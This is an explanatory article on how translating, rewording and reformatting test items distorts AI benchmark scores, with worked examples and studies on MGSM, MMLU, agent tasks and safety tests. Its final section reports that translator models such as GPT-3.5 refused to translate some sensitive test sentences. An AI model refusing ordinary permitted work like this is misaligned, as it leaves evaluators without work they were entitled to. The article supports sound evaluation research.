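# How translating, rewording, generating and reformatting test items distorts AI evaluations

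## What a transformation pipeline does to a test item

In an AI evaluation, testers give a language model a set of questions or tasks, compare each reply with an answer key or scoring rule, and report how many it got right. An *item* is one question or task together with its key, and a *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items that many people use.

Few test items reach a model in their original wording. Testers translate English exam questions into Thai or Swahili, reword old questions that models may have memorised, get one language model to write questions for another, and turn open questions into multiple choice so that a computer can mark the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks that leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% contained data that language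 models had generated. A *transformation pipeline* is the full set of steps that turn source items into prompts, and replies into scores, and the score depends partly on those steps.

A model's score on a test item should depend on the *construct*, the ability or tendency that the testers want to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Testers infer a model's skill at mathematics, for example, from its performance on test items. An *artifact* is a feature of an item or score that comes from the processing and is unrelated to the construct. A *leaked cue* is an artifact that helps a model reach the expected answer without the ability under test. A *meaning error* changes or damages the item's meaning, so that a capable model can fail it.

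Educational testers knew about both problems long before large language models existed. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where stray clues in an item's format let some people answer correctly, making their scores invalidly high. He called the opposite problem "construct-irrelevant difficulty". For example, a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading gives some people invalidly low scores.

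### One item, step by step

Suppose a benchmark of everyday knowledge contains this English item: "Anna wants to weigh flour for a cake, so she needs a (A) thermometer, (B) scale, (C) whisk, (D) timer." The correct answer is B. A tester wants a French version.

The translation system has to pick a French word for "scale". A kitchen scale is a *balance*. *Échelle* can mean the scale of a map, but in everyday French it means a ladder. Picking *échelle* would be a meaning error. It would leave nothing on the list that can weigh flour, so even a model with perfect French and good knowledge of kitchen tools could fail the item.

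The article causes a different problem. English "a" fits all four options, but the French sentence needs *un* or *une*, and a translation system that can see the right answer will write *une*, which needs a feminine noun. *Balance* is feminine, while *thermomètre*, *fouet* and *minuteur* are masculine. The article is then a leaked cue, because a model can answer by grammar and ignore the flour. *Échelle* (ladder) is also feminine, so one item can have both faults. The model then picks the ladder because no other option agrees with the article, and is marked correct.

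Rewording within English carries the same risks. The harmless-sounding paraphrase "Anna is getting flour ready for a cake" makes the whisk a defensible answer.

A *quality gate*, an automatic or human check, then decides which transformed items to keep. One common check translates the French back into English and compares the result with the original. *Échelle* may well come back as "scale" and *une* as "a", so the two English texts match and the gate misses both faults. Checks by a language model can also be lenient. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) had one model rewrite 119 translated Chinese exam items in more natural Chinese and GPT-4o check the rewrites. GPT-4o passed all 119. Two human coders then checked the same 50 of these items. One coder, who was also an author of the paper, passed 49, and the other passed 46. The rewrite that the author rejected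 had dropped the list of statements the question was about, which made the question unanswerable.

The surviving item goes into a prompt template, which adds instructions and option labels. If the translated options already have letters and the template adds its own, an option appears as "A. A. thermomètre". A template may also require a fixed number of options. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam benchmark, where someone had cut five options to four, removing the correct one.

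A model may answer the same item differently the next time it is asked. The *noise floor* is how much results change when the same item is run again unaltered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again in the original order. A tester who doesn't compare the pipeline's results with the noise floor will mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the pipeline.

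A small program called a parser has to find the answer in the model's reply. If the model writes "Anna a besoin d'une balance (B)", a crude parser that takes the first capital letter from A to D will pick the A in "Anna" and mark a correct reply wrong. Real parsers have made similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues found a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" on an arithmetic question that wrote its prices with two decimals. For open answers, a *judge* often replaces the parser. A judge is a language model that labels or grades another model's replies, and it makes errors of its own.

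The pipeline's final output is a one or a zero. The record no longer includes the ladder, the article or the letter in Anna's name.

### Gains, losses and the total

Lin and colleagues split the effect of translation into a part that comes from cues and a part that comes from damaged meaning. The same bookkeeping works for any pipeline:

observed score = score on an ideal natural version + gain from leaked cues − loss from meaning errors

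The ideal natural version asks exactly the same things in wording that a careful native writer would have chosen, with nothing given away and nothing broken. (A parser failure is strictly neither a cue nor a meaning error. It usually adds to the loss.)

Suppose a model would solve 70 of 100 natural items. After transformation, it fails 6 of those 70 because their meaning was damaged, and it solves 5 of the other 30 because the transformation added cues.

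| | Right after processing | Wrong after processing |
|---|---|---|
| Right in natural form | 64 | 6 |
| Wrong in natural form | 5 | 25 |

The observed score is 64 + 5 = 69, a change of one point, although 11 items flipped. Of the 70 items that the model could solve, 6 (nearly 9%) no longer register its ability, but someone who looks only at the total will conclude that the processing did no harm. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code that checks hardware designs, makes the general point that a transformation can even raise total accuracy while breaking a good share of the answers that were right before. More than 11 answers may have changed, because a model can also move from one wrong option to another, as *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) notes. The ladder item, which was both damaged and given away,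 would be counted among the 64.

Something close to this has happened with a real model. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those of late 2026, 209 MMLU items in the original English and again after translation into Chinese and back. Accuracy barely changed, from 74.6% to 74.2%, but the model answered 11 items correctly only in the original and 10 only after the round trip, so a tenth of the items flipped. Some of those flips may be noise.

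Testers can't simply compare scores on a transformed item with scores on its ideal version, because somebody has to write that version. A translator or language model working from the English text puts the item through a pipeline again, which can introduce new errors. A French examiner who starts afresh avoids translation but writes different questions. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, paired machine-translated MMLU with native exams and quizzes in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The share of culturally sensitive items ranged from 14.3% in a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams to 97.8% in a set of questions about Swedish people and events. In Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, it was 27.8%. A gap between translated and native scores can therefore come from subject matter alone.

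The English original can't serve as the ideal version either, because a model may know less French than English, and that weakness belongs in its French score. The original can also be a poor baseline for a paraphrase in the same language, because the model may have memorised the original. Lin and colleagues had to use four indirect estimates of the translation effect, which differ in size.

Testers also cannot rely on a single fixed correction for each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) estimated each item's difficulty from the answers of about 100 models and allowed for some languages being harder overall. Even with that allowance, an average of 48.3% of the tested items in a translated set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% in Global MMLU, were significantly harder or easier than in English. All the models had fewer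 than 20 billion parameters, so the shares may differ for frontier models. The method also cannot show whether a mistranslation, a cue or something else changed a given item's difficulty.

### Levels and rankings

Whether an artifact matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose accurate scores would be 70 for model P and 66 for model Q. An artifact that lowers both by 4 points gives 66 and 62. Both scores are wrong, but P still leads, so someone who only has to choose between the models will choose correctly. Someone checking whether P clears a pass mark of 68 would wrongly conclude that it fails. If a cue instead raises Q's score by 5 points and leaves P's unchanged, perhaps because only Q was trained on text in which that cue is useful, Q scores 71 and ranks above P.

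Uneven effects of this kind can be mistaken for findings about models. In the naturalness experiment by Lin and colleagues, the doubled option labels ("A. A.") appeared only in the rewritten Chinese items, and the first analysis seemed to show that rewriting affected OpenAI's models and Chinese-developed ones differently. The team removed the extra labels and ran the items again. With GLM-4.5 excluded, the difference between the two groups was 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to +6. The parser found a valid answer in only 34% of GLM-4.5's replies to the corrected items, apparently because the model had relied on the doubled labels.

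Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, looked for the same contrast across 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and 10 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When they removed items whose options gave the answer away, the ranking did not change, so the models had gained from those cues about equally or hardly at all. When they removed items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options, models moved by up to two places, more than removing the same number of items at random would explain. Language models flagged the items and agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the split is rough. The ten models also differ a good deal in strength. Balepur and colleagues suspect that closely matched models would change places more readily, which seems right to me, at least arithmetically.

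### Contamination and faults in the source

Two other things distort scores in similar ways and need different remedies.

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test material in some form, not necessarily the exact text. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes exposure to the verbatim item, a paraphrase, the source document, and later discussion of the benchmark, each of which inflates scores by a different mechanism. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) deals with training data that match test items in substance but share no wording with them. Messick would have classed contamination as easiness, since his examples include a reading passage that some pupils already know. But contamination depends on a particular model's training history, so inspecting the item will not reveal it. A leaked cue is in the item itself, and any model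 can exploit it, even one with no exposure to the benchmark.

When testers paraphrase items to defeat memorisation, a lower score may mean that the model can no longer rely on a memorised answer, or that the paraphrase damaged the question. The total score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some items were already wrong before they were transformed. If the flour question's answer key had been "whisk", even a flawless translation would have carried the mistake into French. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) distinguish such inherited errors from those introduced in building a benchmark and from items with no single right answer. They found reasoning errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many generated variants. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam,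 accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with faulty problems or answers. Faulty items can also change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the benchmark's invalid questions were revised.

Comparing source items with their transformed versions will miss an inherited fault, because both versions contain it. Whether a fault counts as inherited depends partly on which version is treated as the source. Truong and colleagues found a Thai exam question in which text-scanning software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, destroying the correct option. This error is an artifact for the people who scanned the exam, but a fault in the source for anyone who later translates the benchmark.

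### What safety tests measure

Most of the examples so far concern knowledge and reasoning, where a higher score means a more able model. Safety tests mainly measure tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests and still helps with innocent ones. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through biology or cyber attacks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, recommends evaluations of potentially dangerous behaviour as one layer of risk management, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

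In a safety test, misunderstanding a reworded prompt can raise a model's score. AIR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests sorted by what regulations and company policies forbid, contains prompts reworded in heavy dialect. One of them uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a character built on a demeaning stereotype. Truong and colleagues found that models that missed the slang and wrote a story about actual birds scored higher, because their misunderstanding was counted as good behaviour.

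In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a meaning error such as a garbled question about laboratory technique lowers the score, making the model look less capable and so less dangerous. This matters most for a *rule-out claim*, a conclusion from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

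## Translating tests of knowledge and reasoning

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that even careful human translation can change what a test measures. They studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. XNLI, a widely used multilingual test of this skill, began as English sentence pairs. Professional translators translated the premises and hypotheses separately into 14 other languages.

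An English premise might be "The committee postponed the meeting until Friday" and its hypothesis "The committee postponed the meeting", which share most of their words. A translator might translate "postponed the meeting" into French as *a reporté la réunion* in the premise and *a ajourné la séance* in the hypothesis. Both translations are good, but the French pair loses most of the shared words. Models of the time treated shared words as a sign of entailment, so they missed entailments in the translated pairs. XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on the original English pairs, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English test pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones. The correct share in every language was a third.

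Artetxe and colleagues then trained the same model on English pairs translated into Finnish and back, so that the training text had the same reduced word overlap as the test. Average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. To test whether the improvement was general, they asked native Spanish speakers to write 2,490 new pairs. Training on translated text did not clearly improve accuracy on these untranslated pairs. The model had been losing points because it was trained on original text and tested on translated text, a loss that researchers had attributed to the difference between English and other languages.

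Which version contains the artifact is debatable. Word overlap is a shortcut, and Artetxe and colleagues note that translation may just have weakened this flaw in the English original. If so, the overlap inflates the English score, and the translated scores are more accurate.

The effect was smaller in reading tests whose translators had seen the question together with the text that answers it. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommended translating whole documents or writing the items from scratch in each language. Benchmark builders have not always followed this advice. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports that the makers of Global MMLU translated questions and answer options separately, which left grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian, and that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated texts. A gendered adjective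 ending can then reveal the right option, as the French article did in the flour question, or point to a wrong one.

### A mathematics test in eleven languages

MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, in English and in professional translations into ten other languages. The reasoning and the numerical answer are the same in every language, so researchers usually take a lower score in one language as evidence that a model reasons less well in it. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, gave the test to 11 models. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French. Eight of the 11 models scored lower in French than in Swahili, which is hard to believe because far more French text is available for training.

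Some of the translations were wrong. One English problem asked how many girls were *not* in the girl scouts, but the German version asked how many were. "5 less" had become "5 times less", and "every second glass" had become "each additional glass". To find such errors, Peter and colleagues looked for translated problems that most of the strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate each of these again, used Gemini to check that all the relevant facts were preserved, and retested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the problem. This method misses errors that don't stop most models from answering correctly. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models inferred the intended meaning, so only a human reader caught the error.

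The parser was also at fault, because it deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, as English does. It read French-style "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. It also failed on Bengali numerals. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, later found the same fault in their own scorer for Greek, where "17.500" means seventeen thousand five hundred. The fault affected only 5 of 1,100 answers, but it penalised exactly those that followed Greek convention. The scorer could also mark a wrong answer as correct, because it read "3,5" (three and a half) as 35.

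Peter and colleagues measured the two repairs separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their cases.

| Model and language | Original test | New parser only | Corrected problems only | Both | English after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

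After both repairs, the gap between languages almost vanished for the strongest models. Scores in the best and worst languages differed by 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and English was not the best language for any of them. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, still scored 18 points lower in Swahili than in English, so that gap looks real.

The near-zero gaps deserve some caution, because the procedure pushes scores towards 100%. It re-examined only problems that strong models failed, and revised them until the models could solve them. Some of those failures may have come from a model's weak grasp of the language, which a simpler rewording would have hidden. Not all the repairs corrected mistranslations. The largest group made problems clearer, often by removing an ambiguity, and some of these ambiguities were already in the English. One problem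 asked how many fish two children had caught but counted starfish in the answer. Still, the new parser alone raised GPT-5's French score by ten points, with no changes to the problems. Peter and colleagues also warn that MGSM has become too easy to show differences that a harder test might reveal.

### How much accuracy translation errors cost

Repairing a benchmark by hand is slow, so other researchers have tried to estimate the damage statistically. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes an early shortcut. When a model fails a translated question, the tester translates that question back into English and asks it again. If the model's answer differs from its answer to the original English question, the translation probably caused the failure.

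In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, using items from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a set of school science questions) that the commercial system DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Some small errors invalidated the item. In a Danish item, a car's stopping distance became its stopping time, and in a Slovene one, feet became metres, which ruined the calculation. A French ethics question used *faux* (factually false) for "wrong" in the moral sense.

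Four language models marked the errors in each translation. The researchers then related these marks to the answers of eight other models, using the following equation:

Pr(correct) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_E·E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. S is defined the same way for faults in the English source. E is 1 if the model solved the item in English, and C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the equation includes E, failures by a model that cannot do the mathematics in any language do not count as evidence against the translation.

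When a translation had at least one marked error, the chance of a correct answer was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on which model marked the errors. For items that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the cases, with an average drop of 6.76 points, so translation errors would account for about 4.3 points of accuracy over the whole test (0.63 × 6.76). Faults in the English source had a smaller and less certain effect.

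These figures are associations. Long technical questions may be harder both to translate and to answer in a second language, and the equation would count both difficulties as effects of translation. The marking was also rough. Thellmann and colleagues compared it with the work of professional translators on 225 texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 for agreement with the translators, and the other three language models scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

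They also used the equation to predict each model's score on an error-free translation. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher and the ranking barely changed, so they conclude that translation errors lower all models' scores by about the same amount. But the equation gives all eight models the same β_T, so its predictions can show little difference in how much errors hurt each model, which makes the stable ranking weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

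### Four estimates for one Chinese benchmark

The errors described so far have mostly lowered scores, but translation could also raise them. A translated question may keep English sentence structure, English ways of framing a problem or American subject matter, and a model trained mainly on English may find it easier than a question a Chinese examiner would write. Researchers call this cue inheritance. Lin and colleagues looked for it in the Chinese translation of MMLU using four kinds of comparison, each of which keeps different things constant.

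| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Result in percentage points, with 95% interval where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Question, model, English as the language | Original wording or wording after a round trip through Chinese | Original ahead by 2.2 (0.1 to 4.4) |
| Annotation | Every item stays as it is | How much English influence an annotator sees in each item | No usable estimate |
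| Native control | Model, Chinese as the language | Translated questions or questions from Chinese exams | GPT-4o: translated ahead by 0.2 (−6.4 to 6.5). Qwen-Max: native ahead by 12.5 (5.9 to 19.0) |
| Matched rewriting | Question, options, answer, model, Chinese as the language | Translated wording or more natural Chinese | Rewritten ahead by 2.5 (−1.7 to 7.1) |

The *back-translation* estimate pools three OpenAI models and two benchmarks, Chinese MMLU and a reading test called Belebele. The round trip is meant to remove some English structure, so that a drop in scores would show the structure had been helping, but the second translation also adds errors that lower scores. The estimate also depends heavily on GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned empty replies. Without that model, it falls to 1.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 3.9.

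For the *annotation* estimate, the researchers planned to have bilingual people rate how visible the English cues were in each item, then check whether models gained most on the items with the most visible cues. They ran only a trial in which a language model rated 30 items. It produced 26 complete ratings, and GPT-4o showed a difference in score on only one of those items. The correlations for the three models were −0.34, 0.00 and +0.05, none distinguishable from zero. The trial had too few items to support or refute a link between cue visibility and score gains.

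The *native control* compared translated MMLU with 545 questions from Chinese regional exams. The three OpenAI models each did about equally well on both. Of the three Chinese-developed models, DeepSeek's chat model scored 7.8 points higher on the native exams and Qwen-Max 12.5 points higher, while GLM-4.5 scored 4 points higher on the translated test, within the margin of error. The DeepSeek and Qwen results could mean that translated tests underrate Chinese models, but the exams also differ from MMLU in subject and style, and Chinese developers may have trained on more material of that kind.

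Only *matched rewriting* changes the wording without changing the content. If inherited cues were inflating the translated score, more natural Chinese should have lowered it. Instead, the score rose slightly, if it changed at all, which fits awkward or damaged translation better than helpful cues.

The gain was concentrated in items that Lin and colleagues had picked out because the OpenAI models all solved them in English but at least one failed them in Chinese. Rewriting raised scores on these items by 10.3 points, while scores fell by 1.5 points on items that the same models had solved in both languages. Part of this contrast would appear even if wording had no effect, because a model that failed an item by bad luck will tend to do better on a second attempt, and a model that got everything right can only do worse. Running the unaltered Chinese items a second time would show how much of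 the 10.3 points is luck.

The four estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. Back-translation never tests a model in Chinese, the native control mixes the effect of translation with that of subject matter, and matched rewriting relies on a language model to produce natural Chinese. None of them shows that English cues substantially inflate Chinese MMLU scores. On the translated test, English-centred models averaged 70.5% and Chinese-developed models 69.4%, whereas cue inheritance would predict a large advantage for the English-centred models.

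The matched rewriting also produced the doubled option labels that caused the false difference between model families. The language model that rewrote the items left the letters "A." to "D." in the option texts, and the prompt program then added its own. Even after the correction, including GLM-4.5's results on the 41 items where the parser succeeded raises the estimated benefit of rewriting for the Chinese-developed group from 2.5 to 5.8 points. Those results aren't comparable with the other models' results on nearly the full set, because they cover only the items GLM-4.5 happened to answer in the expected format.

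### When the translator is related to the tested model

The wording of a machine translation can also favour a model trained on text written by the model that did the translating. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. Much of the training material was Greek reasoning text written by two commercial models from the same family. To test mathematics, they supplemented 250 human-translated GSM8K problems with another 1,095 translated by the same commercial model that had written the mathematical part of the training text.

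The base model scored 95.6% on the human-translated problems, ahead of a version trained on the Greek reasoning text, which scored 93.6%. The order reversed on the machine-translated problems, where the base model dropped to 90.7% and the trained version rose to 95.3%. Two other trained versions also scored higher on the machine translations than on the human ones. The two sets contain different problems, and one may be harder, but a harder set would have lowered every model's score.

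Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the reversal to a shared register, meaning habits of word choice and phrasing. The trained models had learned the commercial model's kind of Greek and were then tested in it. An ordinary contamination check would find nothing, since the models had never seen the problems. The explanation is plausible, though a fresh translation by an unrelated model family would test it more directly. The result also provides little evidence about whether the training improved mathematical ability. When the researchers repeated one training run, changing only the random seed, the average score on a 1,000-item Greek test moved by up to 7.7 points. The 250 human-translated items do show that these particular models rank differently depending on who translated the test.

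This matters for smaller languages other than Greek too, because developers of models for them often have little native text and are tempted to use a large commercial model to produce both training data and test items.

### When a translated test predicts a native one

An imperfect translation of a benchmark may still be useful if the models that do well on it also do well on tests written in the target language. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues tested this with 29 models, from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more. They compared DeepL translations of MMLU with native tests in seven pairings across Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

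The first comparison of rankings used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A τ of 0.89 means that about one pair of models in 18 is in a different order on the two tests, and a τ of 0.51 means that about one pair in four is.

High agreement is easy to get when some models are far stronger than others, because a strong model beats a weak one on almost any test. The second step was therefore stricter. The researchers predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele in the same language, which served as a measure of language proficiency. Then they added the translated MMLU score and checked how much the prediction improved:

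native score = a + b₁·log(size) + b₂·Belebele + b₃·translated MMLU

The improvement, ΔR², is the extra share of the variation in native scores that the translated test explains. Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust if it was statistically significant, b₃ stayed clearly above zero when they resampled the models, and the result held when they removed any one model family.

| Native test | τ | ΔR² | Evidence |
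|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| Estonian regional exam questions | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 0.035 | None |

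Translated MMLU helped most in predicting scores on native tests that covered similar ground, such as medicine or school science. It added almost nothing for the Danish citizenship test, and for Swedish facts the improvement was no greater than chance would explain. MMLU has no questions about minor Swedish celebrities, for example, and translation doesn't add any. But translated MMLU still helped predict scores on the Norwegian quiz, even though that quiz is full of Norwegian culture and geography.

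A second difference is that the Swedish facts test uses open-ended questions, while the other tests are multiple choice. The study cannot show which difference disrupted the link. A small ΔR² can also mean little variation was left to explain. For the Estonian school exams, size and language proficiency already accounted for 95.4% of the variation.

These results concern only how models rank and how closely their scores correlate, so they don't show how well any model will do on a Lithuanian exam. The models also covered a very wide range, so the rankings might agree less among frontier models.

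### Translated agent tasks

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or a booking system. Translating an agent test is harder than translating a question because the same name or value can appear in the user's request, the instructions, the database, the tools and the answer key. If "iced tea" is translated one way in a customer's order and another way in the shop's database, the agent will search for a product that doesn't exist, making the task impossible even if every sentence is translated well.

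In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) found many translation errors in a machine-translated version of GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents. One task asked for a three-letter Olympic country code, and the translator turned the answer, CUB for Cuba, into the Arabic for a lion cub. In a German chess task, the answer key kept the English notation for a rook move, *Rd5*, so a correct answer in German notation, *Td5*, would count as wrong. In another task meant to be translated into German, the translator answered the question and wrote the answer into the prompt in Italian.

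After people reviewed and corrected all 165 tasks in five languages, the success rates of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 29.7% to 62.4% in Hindi, compared with 79.4% in English, so flaws in the test had caused much of its apparent weakness in Hindi.

Error correction accounts for only part of the gain. The reviewers also moved tasks into local settings, for example by replacing American highways and bottle deposits with Korean routes and a Korean recycling scheme, and they adjusted the difficulty of some tasks. Kim and colleagues compared how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's result flipped for different kinds of edit. It flipped in 67.9% of cases where reviewers had flagged a mismatch between the question and the expected answer, and in 40.6% of cases where they had flagged clumsy language. Agents' results vary a good deal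 from run to run, so some would have flipped without any edit, but the difference suggests that a translator with limited time should check the answer key before polishing the language.

Benchmark builders now try to prevent such faults by sorting the text before they translate it. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BabelArena*, put each piece of text into one of three classes:

- Text that must stay exactly as it is, such as tool names, identifiers and dates.
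- Text that a translator can render freely, such as instructions and descriptions.
- Text that needs one fixed translation everywhere, such as product names and cities.

Language models then ran the original and translated versions side by side, and people reviewed the problems this revealed. In a trial with 40 tasks in Chinese, translating each field independently left broken references in eight tasks, compared with one under the full procedure.

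Other teams set different rules for what translation may change. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) describes a shared table of terms that fixes how each recurring name appears throughout a task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) left database contents in English. For its Chinese task instructions, a program checked that every number, date and flight code was unchanged. That check can't detect a missing "not", the error that spoiled the girl-scout problem in MGSM, and the only other check was a single read-through.

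Sorting the text keeps a task solvable, but it can't guarantee that the task is equally clear in every language. BabelArena covers 23 languages, and all five frontier models tested did worse on average in the low-resource languages, those with little text to train on. The translations into these languages were also somewhat worse, averaging 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.28 for the high-resource languages. Human experts scored only the translations into the seven high-resource languages, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the other sixteen, so the true difference in quality is uncertain.

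*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated a customer-service test into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino one layer at a time, to find which parts of a task caused difficulty. The agents, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, completed 62% of tasks when everything was in English and 61% when only the conversation was translated. When only the tool descriptions were translated, agents completed 55%, though this condition included just two of the three models. They completed 51% when the conversation, tools, company policies and database were all translated. A program converted the agents' translated inputs back into the original English values, so the tools and scoring worked identically in every language.

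Part of the drop comes from the language model that plays the customer, not from the agents. Its rate of serious mistakes was 21% in English and between 23% and 31% with everything translated. The translations were mostly sound. Native speakers checked 1,004 pieces of text and found four errors that could change the correct action or result. But reviewers later approved 2,894 corrections across the whole benchmark, and the published scores come from the uncorrected version.

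## Translating tests of refusal and harmful compliance

Mistranslation usually lowers a model's score on a mathematics problem, but it can raise or lower the score on a safety item because most safety items have no answer key. Instead, the item is a request the model should decline, and a judge decides whether the reply was a refusal or harmful help. In the Bengali version of one widely used test set, a question about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming one up. A model that replies with winter driving advice has done nothing wrong. A judge that sees only the reply will count it as safe, but a judge that looks for a refusal, or compares the reply with the English question, may count it as a failure.

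Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous, and translation can make them too easy. In English, "How do I kill a frozen program?" is a reasonable test item because "kill" sounds violent. In a language whose speakers "close" programs, the translated question no longer sounds dangerous, so even a model prone to over-refusal can pass.

The translator and the judge are often safety-trained language models too, and they may decline to handle the material.

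### Refusals, harmful replies and irrelevant replies

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, first in English and then in translation.

| Reply | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 60 |
| Unsafe compliance | 20 | 20 |
| Irrelevant or incoherent | 0 | 20 |

Testers could report different findings from the same replies, depending on which measure they use. After translation, the rate of unsafe replies is still 20%, the refusal rate is 20 points lower, and the unsafe share of relevant replies has risen from 20% to 25%.

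Some studies therefore use more than two labels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, sorted replies into safe, unsafe and invalid, where invalid means unrelated or unnatural text. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, labels replies as safe, unsafe, refusing or ambiguous. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instead counts incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe, so incoherent Hindi can raise a model's safety score.

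Irrelevant replies can be very common. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in English and five Indian languages, and recorded refusals and harmful replies separately. In Kannada the two rates add up to only 42.5%, so more than half of the replies were neither. One model, asked in Kannada for help with an online fraud, replied with facts about the Kannada language. The English rates add up to 44.0%, in the middle of the range for the Indian languages, so the results don't support Shukla and colleagues' conclusion that this grey area grows sharply outside English. The unclassified replies may well be worse in Kannada than in English, but showing that would require a third label.

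### Translators that refuse or soften

*MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations of a general-purpose test set, and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The untranslated sentences all touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives or racial stereotypes. The target language also mattered, as a sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter for Czech. Models trained specifically to translate refuse less often, as *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found with toxic text.

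Dedicated translation models may still soften the text. *DetoxLLM* (2024) used one to translate 1,000 toxic English texts into eight languages and back, and a classifier then rated them much less toxic. Each text was translated twice, so a single translation probably removes less of the toxicity.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) give the fullest record of these problems in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. They used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets, five of them about safety or conversation, into 11 languages. They logged failures for two of the sets, where 978 of the 6,820 translations (14%) failed the first time. A trial in Thai had produced refusals, broken formatting and missing messages, so the 978 are not all refusals. Repeated attempts, at first with GPT-4o, reduced the failures to four. A team that silently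 dropped failed translations would have lost up to a seventh of these two sets.

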